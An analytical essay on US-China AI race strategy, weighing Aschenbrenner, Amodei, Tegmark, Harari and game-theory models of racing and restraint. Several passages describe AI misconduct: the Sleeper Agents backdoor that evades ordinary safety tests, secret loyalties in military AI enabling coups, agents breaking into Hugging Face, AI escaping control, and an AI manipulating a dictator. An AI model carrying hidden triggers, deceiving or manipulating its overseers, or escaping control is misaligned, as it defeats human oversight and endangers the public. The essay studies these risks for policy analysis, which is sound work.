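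An eight-month lead might not be decisive. With research going ten times faster, it would amount to less than seven years of military progress, well short of the lead in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner might reply that research could speed up far more than that, or that superhuman hackers could disable an army before anyone built a new weapon. But most weapons have to be built in factories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why people treat AI models as decisive and neglect manufacturing, energy and engineers. In his own essay on DeepSeek, Amodei gives China the edge if the two countries' AI is equally good, partly because of China's factories. Those factories would still matter if China were a few months behind.

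### Would Americans spend the lead on safety?

The 2013 race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a team that knows it has a bigger lead takes more precautions. But the lead in that model is over the closest rival, which for an American company is usually another American company.

Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 and a Chinese company has 0.50. If every team is completely hostile to the others, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.05, its margin over the second American company. If the two American companies acted as one team, the leader could choose 0.30. This invented example shows that a national lead does not by itself make companies careful. Amodei's proposal that companies in democracies agree on limits addresses this problem, though he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

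That support was missing in September 2026. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. This gives little support to the premise that the United States would use its lead to slow down, since it was ahead and its president wanted to keep going.

The lead may also be too short to allow a slowdown. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If China is eight months behind and keeps going, an American delay of that length would erase the lead. The United States would need to widen the gap first or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wanted to try both. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

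The two efforts may conflict. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks American pressure can still be useful if Washington threatens to restrict trade in order to get a deal that binds both countries. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, China would sign a deal only after it had lost the AI race.

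### Who could restrain the winner?

Aschenbrenner expects anyone who holds superintelligence to feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and hopes America's constitutional tradition will stop them from acting on it. That tradition depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers who can reject an illegal order, officials who can resign and tell the newspapers, and members of Congress who can withhold the money an army needs to pay its troops. Machines that obey one leader would weaken these checks in the United States as well as in China.

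Amodei accepted much of this in 2026. He wrote that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, governments could use them to get around the safeguards that stop armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens, and that some democracies were already eroding those safeguards. In the United States, he wrote, it would probably be constitutional for the government to record conversations in public places. In the past nobody could have gone through so many recordings, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He suggested new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

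His company's own contracts raise the same concern. According to The Decoder, critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a software company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants. The contracts are consistent with Amodei's view that democracies need AI for defence. But he also wants to restrain the US government and wants the public to watch Anthropic closely, and Anthropic earns money from that government.

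Even if the US government answered to American voters, people in other countries would have no vote on how it used an unbeatable army. China would be in the same position if it had accepted a promise of non-interference.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Amodei says he has no hostility toward China and ranks the Party first because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy and surveillance show only how a government treats its own citizens. It argues that whether a country endangers others depends on whether it is aggressive, and that an autocracy need not be.

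The objection is valid but limited. Repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of what the Party would do with better surveillance, but weaker evidence that it would try to conquer the world. China's threats against Taiwan, which Aschenbrenner also cites, bear more directly on that question. A comparison based on aggression would also have to count American wars, and might not produce the clear ranking that Amodei wants.

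Another reason to prefer an American lead is that voters can still remove an American leader, and courts can still obstruct him, at least until he has an army that cannot refuse his orders. Free societies also argue in public about their moral mistakes, which matters if the winner will shape the world for a very long time. And since the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow at first, leaving both countries too frightened to slow down.

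Some people who fear loss of control come close to the opposite conclusion, that the Party would be the safer custodian of AI. They reason that a party determined to share power with nobody would be quick to stop an AI system that might take power from it. But the research on dictatorships found that officials in such a system have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors. An engineer who notices that a model is deceiving its operators may similarly say nothing. Americans have the advantage of more open criticism, but OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after its agents had broken in.

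These comparisons assume that the winning country controls what it builds. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in charge of an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. If alignment fails, whether the engineers stopped in time will matter much more than the winning country's political system.

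## Would AGI end one-party rule or entrench it? The dispute since 2024

Between October and December 2024, Max Tegmark argued repeatedly that no government could win a race to AGI, and that China's leaders would stay out of one to protect their own power. Other writers agree that the Party could lose its power because of AI, but expect that power to pass to insiders, to a company or to the software that advises the leader. The opposing view is that AI would free the Party from needing anyone's cooperation and make its rule far harder to end.

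### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark (2024) attacks Amodei's strategy in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He sees it this way because he thinks engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

In November he applied this to Beijing at the Web Summit in Lisbon. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he said there was "no incentive for any government, including the Chinese government" to build something that would take away its power. A Future of Life Institute newsletter carried a shorter version of his argument, that AGI is "so uncontrollable that China won't want it either". He told CNBC much the same thing in December.

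His prediction depends on four premises:

- Nobody knows how to control AGI.
- The Party cannot keep power if something more powerful than the Party exists.
- China's leaders will recognise this.
- They can stop Chinese companies from building AGI.

If all four are true, Beijing should hold back regardless of what Washington does, and no treaty is necessary. Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, quotes Tegmark as saying that China would set safety standards to stop its own companies from causing harm, and that Americans would do the same "not to appease China" but for their own purposes. Tegmark told the Web Summit audience that cooperation would come afterwards, when the two governments would start to worry about North Korea and other countries and push the rest of the world to sign a moratorium on AGI until somebody had solved the control problem.

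Tegmark wants governments to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as finding new medicines or driving cars. He includes today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. In Lisbon he described a way to ensure that a tool is safe. People would write a specification, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. People would not need to understand how the AI did it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

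Readers of the essay doubted that this would work outside mathematics and software, since nobody can list every way a program might harm the world. The Party would have the same problem, because a computer cannot check whether a program meets the condition "does not endanger political security".

### Is AGI uncontrollable?

Tegmark gives several reasons for his first premise. Companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views. He expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, programming tools and other software, and research on controlling such systems had barely begun in 2024. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, adds that a system better than humans at solving problems would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Competition would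 also tempt each side to hand more decisions to its machines.

He also points out that regulators of other dangerous technologies require risk figures of a kind no company can offer for AGI. A jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and a nuclear reactor a similarly small risk of meltdown per year.

These are good reasons to think that nobody has made AGI safe, but they do not prove that it would escape. Tegmark tends to infer the second claim from the first, as when he told the Lisbon audience that AI systems smarter than people "will take control". Some readers who shared his worries thought that adding tools might make an AI easier to watch, because other software could inspect every program it runs and every note it stores. Another pointed out that a government might build AGI in a sealed laboratory to find out how dangerous it was. Such a government could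 accept everything Tegmark says about the danger and spend even more on the race. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 is evidence against relying on sealed laboratories, although the agents involved were not AGI.

The premise applies to the United States as much as to China, and Tegmark said so. Yet eight days after his Lisbon talk, he condemned the congressional commission's proposal for an American AGI programme. If fear of losing power were enough to stop a government, it should have stopped the American one, which had heard the warnings from the heads of the country's leading AI companies. Replying to readers of *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark blamed a well-funded campaign to persuade leaders that AGI is controllable, and compared it to the tobacco industry's. That may be right, but then his prediction that China will hold back depends on its leaders believing him.

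The Party has more to lose than an American president, who has to leave office after two terms at most. It hopes to rule indefinitely, so a given risk of losing control may matter more to Beijing than to Washington.

His second premise is too broad. The Party has ruled since 1949 without having the world's strongest army, so it can evidently tolerate a more powerful rival abroad, as long as that rival does not try to overthrow it. It can also tolerate powerful tools, and a superintelligence that did exactly what the Politburo told it to do would be no more of a rival than China's nuclear arsenal is. The second premise therefore holds only if the first one does.

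### Would China's leaders see the danger?

On a Twitter broadcast in July 2023, Elon Musk told two members of the US Congress about his visit to China at the end of May, the South China Morning Post reported. He said he had warned senior leaders there that a digital superintelligence could take the Party's power. He thought the warning had "resonated", because no government wants a machine to unseat it, and that it helped to explain why China was regulating AI.

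MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) lists Musk's meetings with the ministers in charge of commerce and technology and with the Party secretary of Shanghai. It also cites a Reuters report of a meeting, announced by neither Musk nor the government, with Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and the sixth-highest official in the Party. But the account of what Musk told them is his own, and he had a reason to describe Beijing as sensible, because his company Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and a Chinese battery supplier. He probably did not start the regulation. China had published its draft rules for chatbots in April, and the Party's National Security Commission discussed AI on 30 May, apparently the day he arrived.

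Chinese leaders have sources other than visiting businessmen for such warnings. Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined Tegmark on the panel that Senator Sanders convened in 2026. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, the discussion stressed risks that no country can manage alone. Xi himself spoke of a "loss of control" that summer, so the idea has reached the top of the Party. It is less certain that anyone there thinks a Chinese project is likely to cause it.

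A leader who accepts the danger in general also has to recognise it in time. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a system that its developers cannot control. A ban on AGI would need a measurable limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power, and the company or ministry that wanted to exceed that limit would know the most about the risk.

### Schaefer's objection

The crackdown on Ant Group and other technology companies leaves little doubt that the Party can discipline them, but it is less clear that it would want to. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Chinese AI policy has mainly followed the leaders' confidence in the country's technology and the strength of its economy. DeepSeek's success raised that confidence while the economy was weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. A government that badly needs growth would lose a lot by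 stopping its most successful companies.

Governments and individuals could also build AGI, not just companies. As one reader of Tegmark's essay objected, a government can impose strict safety standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its army. Another reader expected training to become cheap enough within ten years to build AGI in small private data centres, then on home computers. Governments would eventually have to inspect or confiscate private machines. The Party is better equipped to do this than most governments, but it could not do it in other countries.

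In the CNBC report, Kendra Schaefer objected that Beijing would restrict AGI at home while trying to dominate the technology. It treated the internet similarly, keeping the benefits while limiting what citizens could do with them. On this view, the Party could pursue AGI without giving up control, by keeping it off people's phones and giving it to ministries, approved companies and the army.

This would address the danger from users but not the one Tegmark has in mind, since an AGI that no ordinary citizen can use could still escape from a military laboratory. Schaefer's forecast could hold even if she is wrong about the technology, because it requires only that China's leaders think they can control what they build, and governments have often been wrong about such things. Her prediction of what Beijing would do has the better evidence, because the Party has repeatedly adopted technologies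 it considered risky. Tegmark could still be right that the AGI would then escape the Party's control.

### Harari's argument about the single ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship without escaping confinement, by manipulating the dictator. He made this argument in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, and repeated it to the Romanian news site Spotmedia in *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". *Nexus* calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

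A ruler cannot read every report, so other people decide what reaches him. Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news of Rome. An AI could gradually take over that role, first summarising reports, then ranking the threats in them, then drafting possible responses. The leader would still sign the orders, but he would choose from options the software had written. Harari considers this far more likely than a robot rebellion, and says the only thing missing is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

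Harari adds that subordinates have always been the main danger to autocrats, and that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution. Svolik's count of how authoritarian leaders lost office supports him.

A reviewer in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* objects that Harari gives AI an agency and intent that it does not have. Tegmark answers this kind of objection by saying that someone running from a heat-seeking missile does not care whether it has goals in any human sense. That works for missiles because an engineer gave them a target, but a program that advises a ruler might have nothing similar. If its developers trained it to win his approval, it would probably flatter him, and he would make worse decisions. But flattery alone would not make him a puppet, because the advice would also have to keep pushing him in the same direction.

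Harari's argument therefore covers two outcomes: AI leaving a dictator badly informed and AI taking control of him. Political scientists had already given good reasons to expect the first, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

He also simplifies China, where the army, the ministries and the provinces all send reports to Beijing. China has hundreds of AI services, so Xi's staff could put the same question to several systems and compare the answers. Comparing them would help less if the systems had learned from the same text or copied one another, because they would make the same mistakes. Officials who noticed something odd might also be afraid to contradict a system the leader trusted. If an AI captured Xi, the Party might go on ruling in name for years without anyone outside his office knowing.

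### Coups by insiders and companies

People could also exploit the same dependence for their own ends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to seize a country. Most coups need many supporters to occupy the television station, arrest the ministers and give orders that the soldiers will follow, but AI could do much of that work.

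Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI might enable a coup. A head of government or an army commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The people who run an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup for whoever trained them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design until nobody could resist them. They stress that this could happen even in an established democracy.

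The concern about secret loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A preference for one general or company is harder to hide than a response to a date, but China's official tests would be poorly suited to finding it. They score a model's answers to a bank of questions, and a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears. The Party would have to examine the training itself, with help from engineers at the companies it was checking.

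If a Chinese company tried to take power, the Party could arrest its managers and seize its computers, as long as the police and data centre staff obeyed. The company would have to succeed before anyone noticed, or make itself so necessary to the army and the ministries that the Party did not dare to act. The leader is in the best position, followed by a security minister or a top general, who already commands armed people and whose access to the AI system looks normal.

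To prevent such coups, Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying the most important ones from independent suppliers. The Party could do part of this, since it is used to having agencies watch each other and has several competing AI companies to buy from. But all these agencies and companies ultimately answer to the same leader, so the safeguards would protect him from a coup by any of them but would not protect the Party if he carried one out himself.

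### Could job losses bring the Party down?

AI might also damage the regime by putting its citizens out of work. The Party relies on economic performance for public consent, so mass unemployment would deprive it of one source of support even if every AI system obeyed. Harari's *Nexus* notes that the Nazi Party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and took power a few years later, after unemployment in Germany had reached about 25 per cent.

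Germany was a democracy, though, and angry people could vote for an extreme party. The unemployed in China would have to organise, which the Party's censors and police work hard to prevent. The Party has also survived mass layoffs before, despite many local protests, when state firms cut more than 20 million workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Private companies were growing fast then and hired many of the people who had lost their jobs. AI could reduce hiring in state and private companies at the same time, and by 2025 the economy was already weak. But a government that owned or taxed the machines could afford to pay people who no longer had work. Much would depend on which jobs AI replaced first. The worst case for the Party is that AI replaces clerks and factory workers well before it can replace police, because millions of people would then have a reason to protest while the state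 still depended on human police to stop them.

### Machines that do not refuse

If AI could replace the police as well, rulers would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders, a weakness that has ended other dictatorships. Ceauşescu fell because soldiers stopped shooting. In China in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters. He went to prison and other commanders obeyed, but the Party's leaders could not be certain beforehand how many would refuse.

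Surveillance used to need an enormous number of people too. Harari told Spotmedia that the Securitate, Ceauşescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height. That was about one for every 50 people in a country of some 23 million, and they still could not follow everyone all the time. A future dictator could use phones, cameras and drones to collect the information and AI to analyse it. Harari gives the early example of Iran, where the government uses facial recognition to identify women who drive without a hijab and may then confiscate their cars.

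To repress dissent, a regime needs people to identify dissidents, decide what to do about them and arrest them. It also needs people to keep the state running by collecting taxes, repairing equipment and supplying electricity. AI already does some of the surveillance and could soon make many of the decisions. In China, police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. Automating the work of arresting people and dispersing crowds would take large numbers of robots or armed drones, which would need factories, spare parts and technicians.

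A ruler with such machines would therefore still depend on some people, but far fewer, and he could pay them very well and watch them closely. Each would also matter more than an ordinary policeman, whose refusal to follow an order changes almost nothing. A technician who can shut down every drone in Beijing could decide who governs. The ruler's safety would depend on whether he could divide that power among enough people that none of them could shut down the machines alone.

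Harari also sees an economic advantage for dictators. In the twentieth century the United States, which spread information and decisions widely, did better than the Soviet Union, where officials in Moscow could not process everything that reached them. If AI took over the officials' work, he thinks, central control might become the better system, and a dictatorship could then deliver prosperity as well as order. Yang's work on censorship is a reason for caution, because faster analysis does not help much when people hide what they think.

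Even with obedient machines, a dictatorship can also end because a foreign power defeats it or its leader dies. One-party states have been good at surviving their leaders' deaths because the party continues and has officials ready to take over. If the machines obey only one man, nobody commands them when he dies. If they obey whoever holds his office, the next succession struggle will be more dangerous, since the winner will control a force that cannot refuse him and the losers will have no protection.

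The transition might also be risky. Generals and police chiefs have influence because the leader needs them. They would see the replacements coming, and those who expected to lose influence would have a reason to obstruct the project or to act against the leader while their men still obeyed them.

Still, the case for entrenchment is strong if the machines are obedient. Soldiers have decided past revolutions by refusing orders, and none of the remaining dangers gives ordinary people a way to remove the government. No one can know whether such a regime would be permanent, but a dictatorship that no longer had to fear its own army could last much longer than those of the past.

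### States that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans the outcome. It argues that people influence their societies both through formal means such as voting and because governments and companies cannot function without them. A state that needs healthy workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to look after them, even if it does not care about them. As AI takes over more of the work, that reason weakens, and the state can ignore its people with less harm to itself.

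China's citizens would have more to lose from this than Americans, at least at first. They cannot vote the Party out, so most of their influence comes from being needed. They can strike, work slowly, leave for another province or protest in numbers that worry local officials. An American whose labour nobody needs still has a vote, although Kulveit and his co-authors think that formal rights would also lose their force over time.

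Oil states offer a partial comparison, since they can pay for government without taxing their people much. Several Gulf monarchies have used the money to give citizens generous benefits while allowing them no say in politics. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. So a government that does not need its people may still treat them well, and the institutions it already has can make a large difference. But even oil states need human soldiers, doctors and officials, while a state with very capable AI might not.

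At this stage the process strengthens the Party, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect it to continue until it reaches the rulers too. If a ministry that waits for human approval does worse than one that lets AI decide, competition between ministries, companies and countries will push people out of one decision after another. China's leaders would keep their titles but understand less and less of what the state was doing. They would lose political control despite having defeated every human rival, and the loss would be too gradual to identify a day when they should have stopped.

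The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody will stop handing decisions to AI. A ruling party that can forbid private companies to build AGI could also require human approval for certain decisions, and the Chinese Communist Party has been more willing than most to give up efficiency for control. Keeping that requirement would be harder if the Party believed that the United States was gaining an advantage by removing such limits. The argument is also theoretical, since no country has yet handed over enough decisions to test it.

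### An illustrative choice

The SCMP commentary that told the story of the chatbot and the Chinese dream argued that Beijing knows others are pursuing superintelligence and so "must compete to win", even at the risk of releasing something it cannot control. A simple sum shows when that would be true for a Party that cared only about staying in power. It needs three numbers:

- r is the probability that the Party loses power if it builds AGI.
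- q is the probability that the United States builds AGI.
- h is the probability that the Party falls if the United States builds AGI and China does not.

The Party's chances of survival are then:

if it builds: 1 − r

if it abstains: 1 − (q × h)

Suppose, using invented figures, that r is 30 per cent, q is 80 per cent and h is 50 per cent. Building gives the Party a 70 per cent chance of survival, while abstaining gives it 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 60 per cent. The Party therefore builds, despite a 30 per cent chance of losing power. If an agreement cuts q, the probability that the United States builds, to 20 per cent, abstaining gives the Party a 90 per cent chance of survival, so it holds back.

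| Probability that the United States builds | Party survives if it abstains | Party survives if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% |

The two choices are equal when q is r/h, which is 60 per cent here. An agreement would therefore have to convince Beijing that the probability of an American AGI was clearly below 60 per cent, but it would not have to make American restraint certain.

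Tegmark sets r in the formula close to 100 per cent, so abstaining is better whatever the United States does. Schaefer, by contrast, expects Beijing to act as if r were small.

With the figures in the example, if China knew that the United States would not build, it would be certain to survive by abstaining but would have only a 70 per cent chance if it built. The situation is therefore not the prisoner's dilemma that Alex Capri described, in which China would do better by building even then. China builds because it fears that the United States will, and reliable information about the other side could remove that fear. If engineers got better at controlling AI and r fell to 5 per cent, building would give China a 95 per cent chance of survival, against 90 per cent for keeping to the agreement, so it would do better by cheating.

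Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that a Chinese AGI would protect the Party completely from an American one. If it gave no protection, the Party would have to survive both dangers, and its chance of doing so would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if it didn't build. For building to be the better choice, a Chinese AGI would have to cut the danger from the American one from 40 per cent to about 14 per cent. Chinese missiles and factories might deter an American president, but they would do little against a system that had already escaped its American owners' control.

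The calculation also treats the American decision as fixed, although a Chinese programme would make an American one more likely, and vice versa. It leaves out middle courses, such as building everything short of AGI, stealing the finished model or preparing to sabotage the other side's data centres. It also ignores what AI would do for China's economy and army if all went well, and the difference between losing power to a rival faction and losing it to a machine that might kill everyone.

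Nobody knows the three numbers, and the people who supply estimates to the leadership may have a stake in the answer. The calculation also assumes that the Party has a single interest. A general who expects machines to replace his troops may prefer not to build AGI even when doing so would improve the Party's chances. Xi, who is 73, might accept a high risk to the Party in the 2040s in return for unchallenged control during his lifetime.

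## Race policy in 2025 and the argument that racing defeats itself

China's leaders would find it easier to decide about AGI if they knew how likely the United States was to build it. In 2025 the American government made winning an AI race its official policy, but its decisions about chips often did not fit that aim. Critics replied that a race to superintelligence would endanger the country that won it.

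### A race becomes official policy

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. A week later, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published an open letter to Trump as a newspaper advertisement, saying America had to win the "AI war". Transformer notes that Wang and other Silicon Valley executives had argued for years that China threatened the existence of American democracy and that America had to win at all costs. The investor Marc Andreessen had used the same argument against AI safety rules, describing a Chinese victory as the greatest risk of AI.

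On 23 January Trump ordered officials to remove AI policies that he thought held back American companies. In a speech to a summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In the same speech against regulation, he accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for surveillance, military power and propaganda abroad. Amodei had used similar fears to argue for chip controls.

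Companies made the same connection. In March, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. The government was also losing AI expertise. Rendall and colleagues report that early in 2025 a cost-cutting drive targeted recently hired federal employees for dismissal, including most of those who worked on AI and some who worked on AI safety.

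The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July. The plan aimed to remove regulations, build data centres and power supplies, and persuade other countries to use American AI. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of the most advanced models. It treated winning mainly as having the largest AI ecosystem rather than reaching AGI, so that the rest of the world would depend on American technology and standards.

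*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) helps tell such races apart by distinguishing people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others, people who expect humanity to lose control of it, and people who expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power between states. The Action Plan mostly fits the last view, while the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project fits the first. A country that comes second in a race for customers can still defend itself. But the American president says that whoever wins at AI wins, so Beijing cannot be sure which race it faces.

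### Which chips China may buy

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced American chips most countries could buy, partly to stop China from getting them through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described the rethink as good news for Nvidia and for India, Singapore and Malaysia, which had faced limits.

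Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden-era controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said that China could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee.

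Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who relied on Nvidia would be slower to switch to Chinese chips. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the Biden-era controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. It also pointed to a commercial motive, since American technology companies could earn little more from hardware restrictions and were looking for customers abroad. The administration now prioritized exporting a complete American "stack" of chips, data storage and AI models.

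Rendall and his co-authors take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle world politics would be very unlikely to sell its main rival the means to build one for a 25 per cent fee. The sales make more sense if officials think they are competing for market share.

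### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address people who want a race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

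The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if AI improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up, or see defeat coming and intervene. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities can resist American demands. So an American project that seriously pursued such an advantage would look to Beijing like a plan to disarm China. China's leaders would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with hackers or conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not start a nuclear war over data centres. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

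The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, and each one weakens the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and Soviet spies got into even the original Manhattan Project.
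- China might think it could win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States pays for a superintelligence that both countries get, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it worse. Losing control of an AI system that could defeat every army would be terrible. And AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country such a lead, which would leave engineers little time to check whether their safeguards still worked.

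The last danger is domestic, because whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States would have over China. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how its government used the system. Katzke and Futerman are concerned about American democracy, but the Party would face the same danger from insiders.

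Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is much weaker against the Action Plan, and they themselves say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

The first assumption may also be false. The political scientist James Fearon challenges it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI will not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal or a perfect defence against one. The defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the plan in the real world. If he is right, no country needs to race for a decisive advantage or start a war to stop a rival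 from gaining one. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly feared for its nuclear weapons might still attack.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The simplest reply from advocates of racing is that one country's restraint does not bind the other. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will do so if the United States does not, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds superintelligence, despite the risk to humanity.

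Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use the prisoner's dilemma, the model that Alex Capri applied to the two countries. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the model to the organisation's own work in the 1950s. Each state ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, in this order:

race alone > both hold back > both race > hold back alone

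Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does.

Katzke and Futerman think the first two outcomes are the wrong way round. If racing can lead to war, loss of control or a coup, a government should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these values for each state:

| A state's choice | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
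|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The order of the numbers in their table is confusing, but this is the reading that fits their explanation.) Each state should now do whatever it expects the other to do. If the 2 became a 12, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma. The two models therefore differ only in whether winning alone is better than nobody racing. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be better than a world in which China might cheat, while Tegmark thinks nobody would win the race.

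The payoffs also determine how much trust a state needs. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The two are equal when p is 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a state should hold back if it sees even a 12 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

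That conclusion depends heavily on the 2. If racing alone is worth w instead, the required probability is 1/(11 − w):

| Value of racing alone (w) | Required probability that the rival holds back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |

Even in a trust dilemma, a government that thinks winning alone would be nearly as good as mutual restraint therefore needs very good inspections. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous lowers w and makes an agreement easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses other models and reaches a compatible result, that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

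Arms control is rare partly because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect than AI in general. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and neither the army nor the economy would depend on a system that did not exist yet. They also suggest using whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips.

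For part of this argument, Katzke and Futerman rely on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are less hopeful. In the RAND collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are often identical and used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and his co-authors expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so an agreement based on counting data centres might work only temporarily.

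### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

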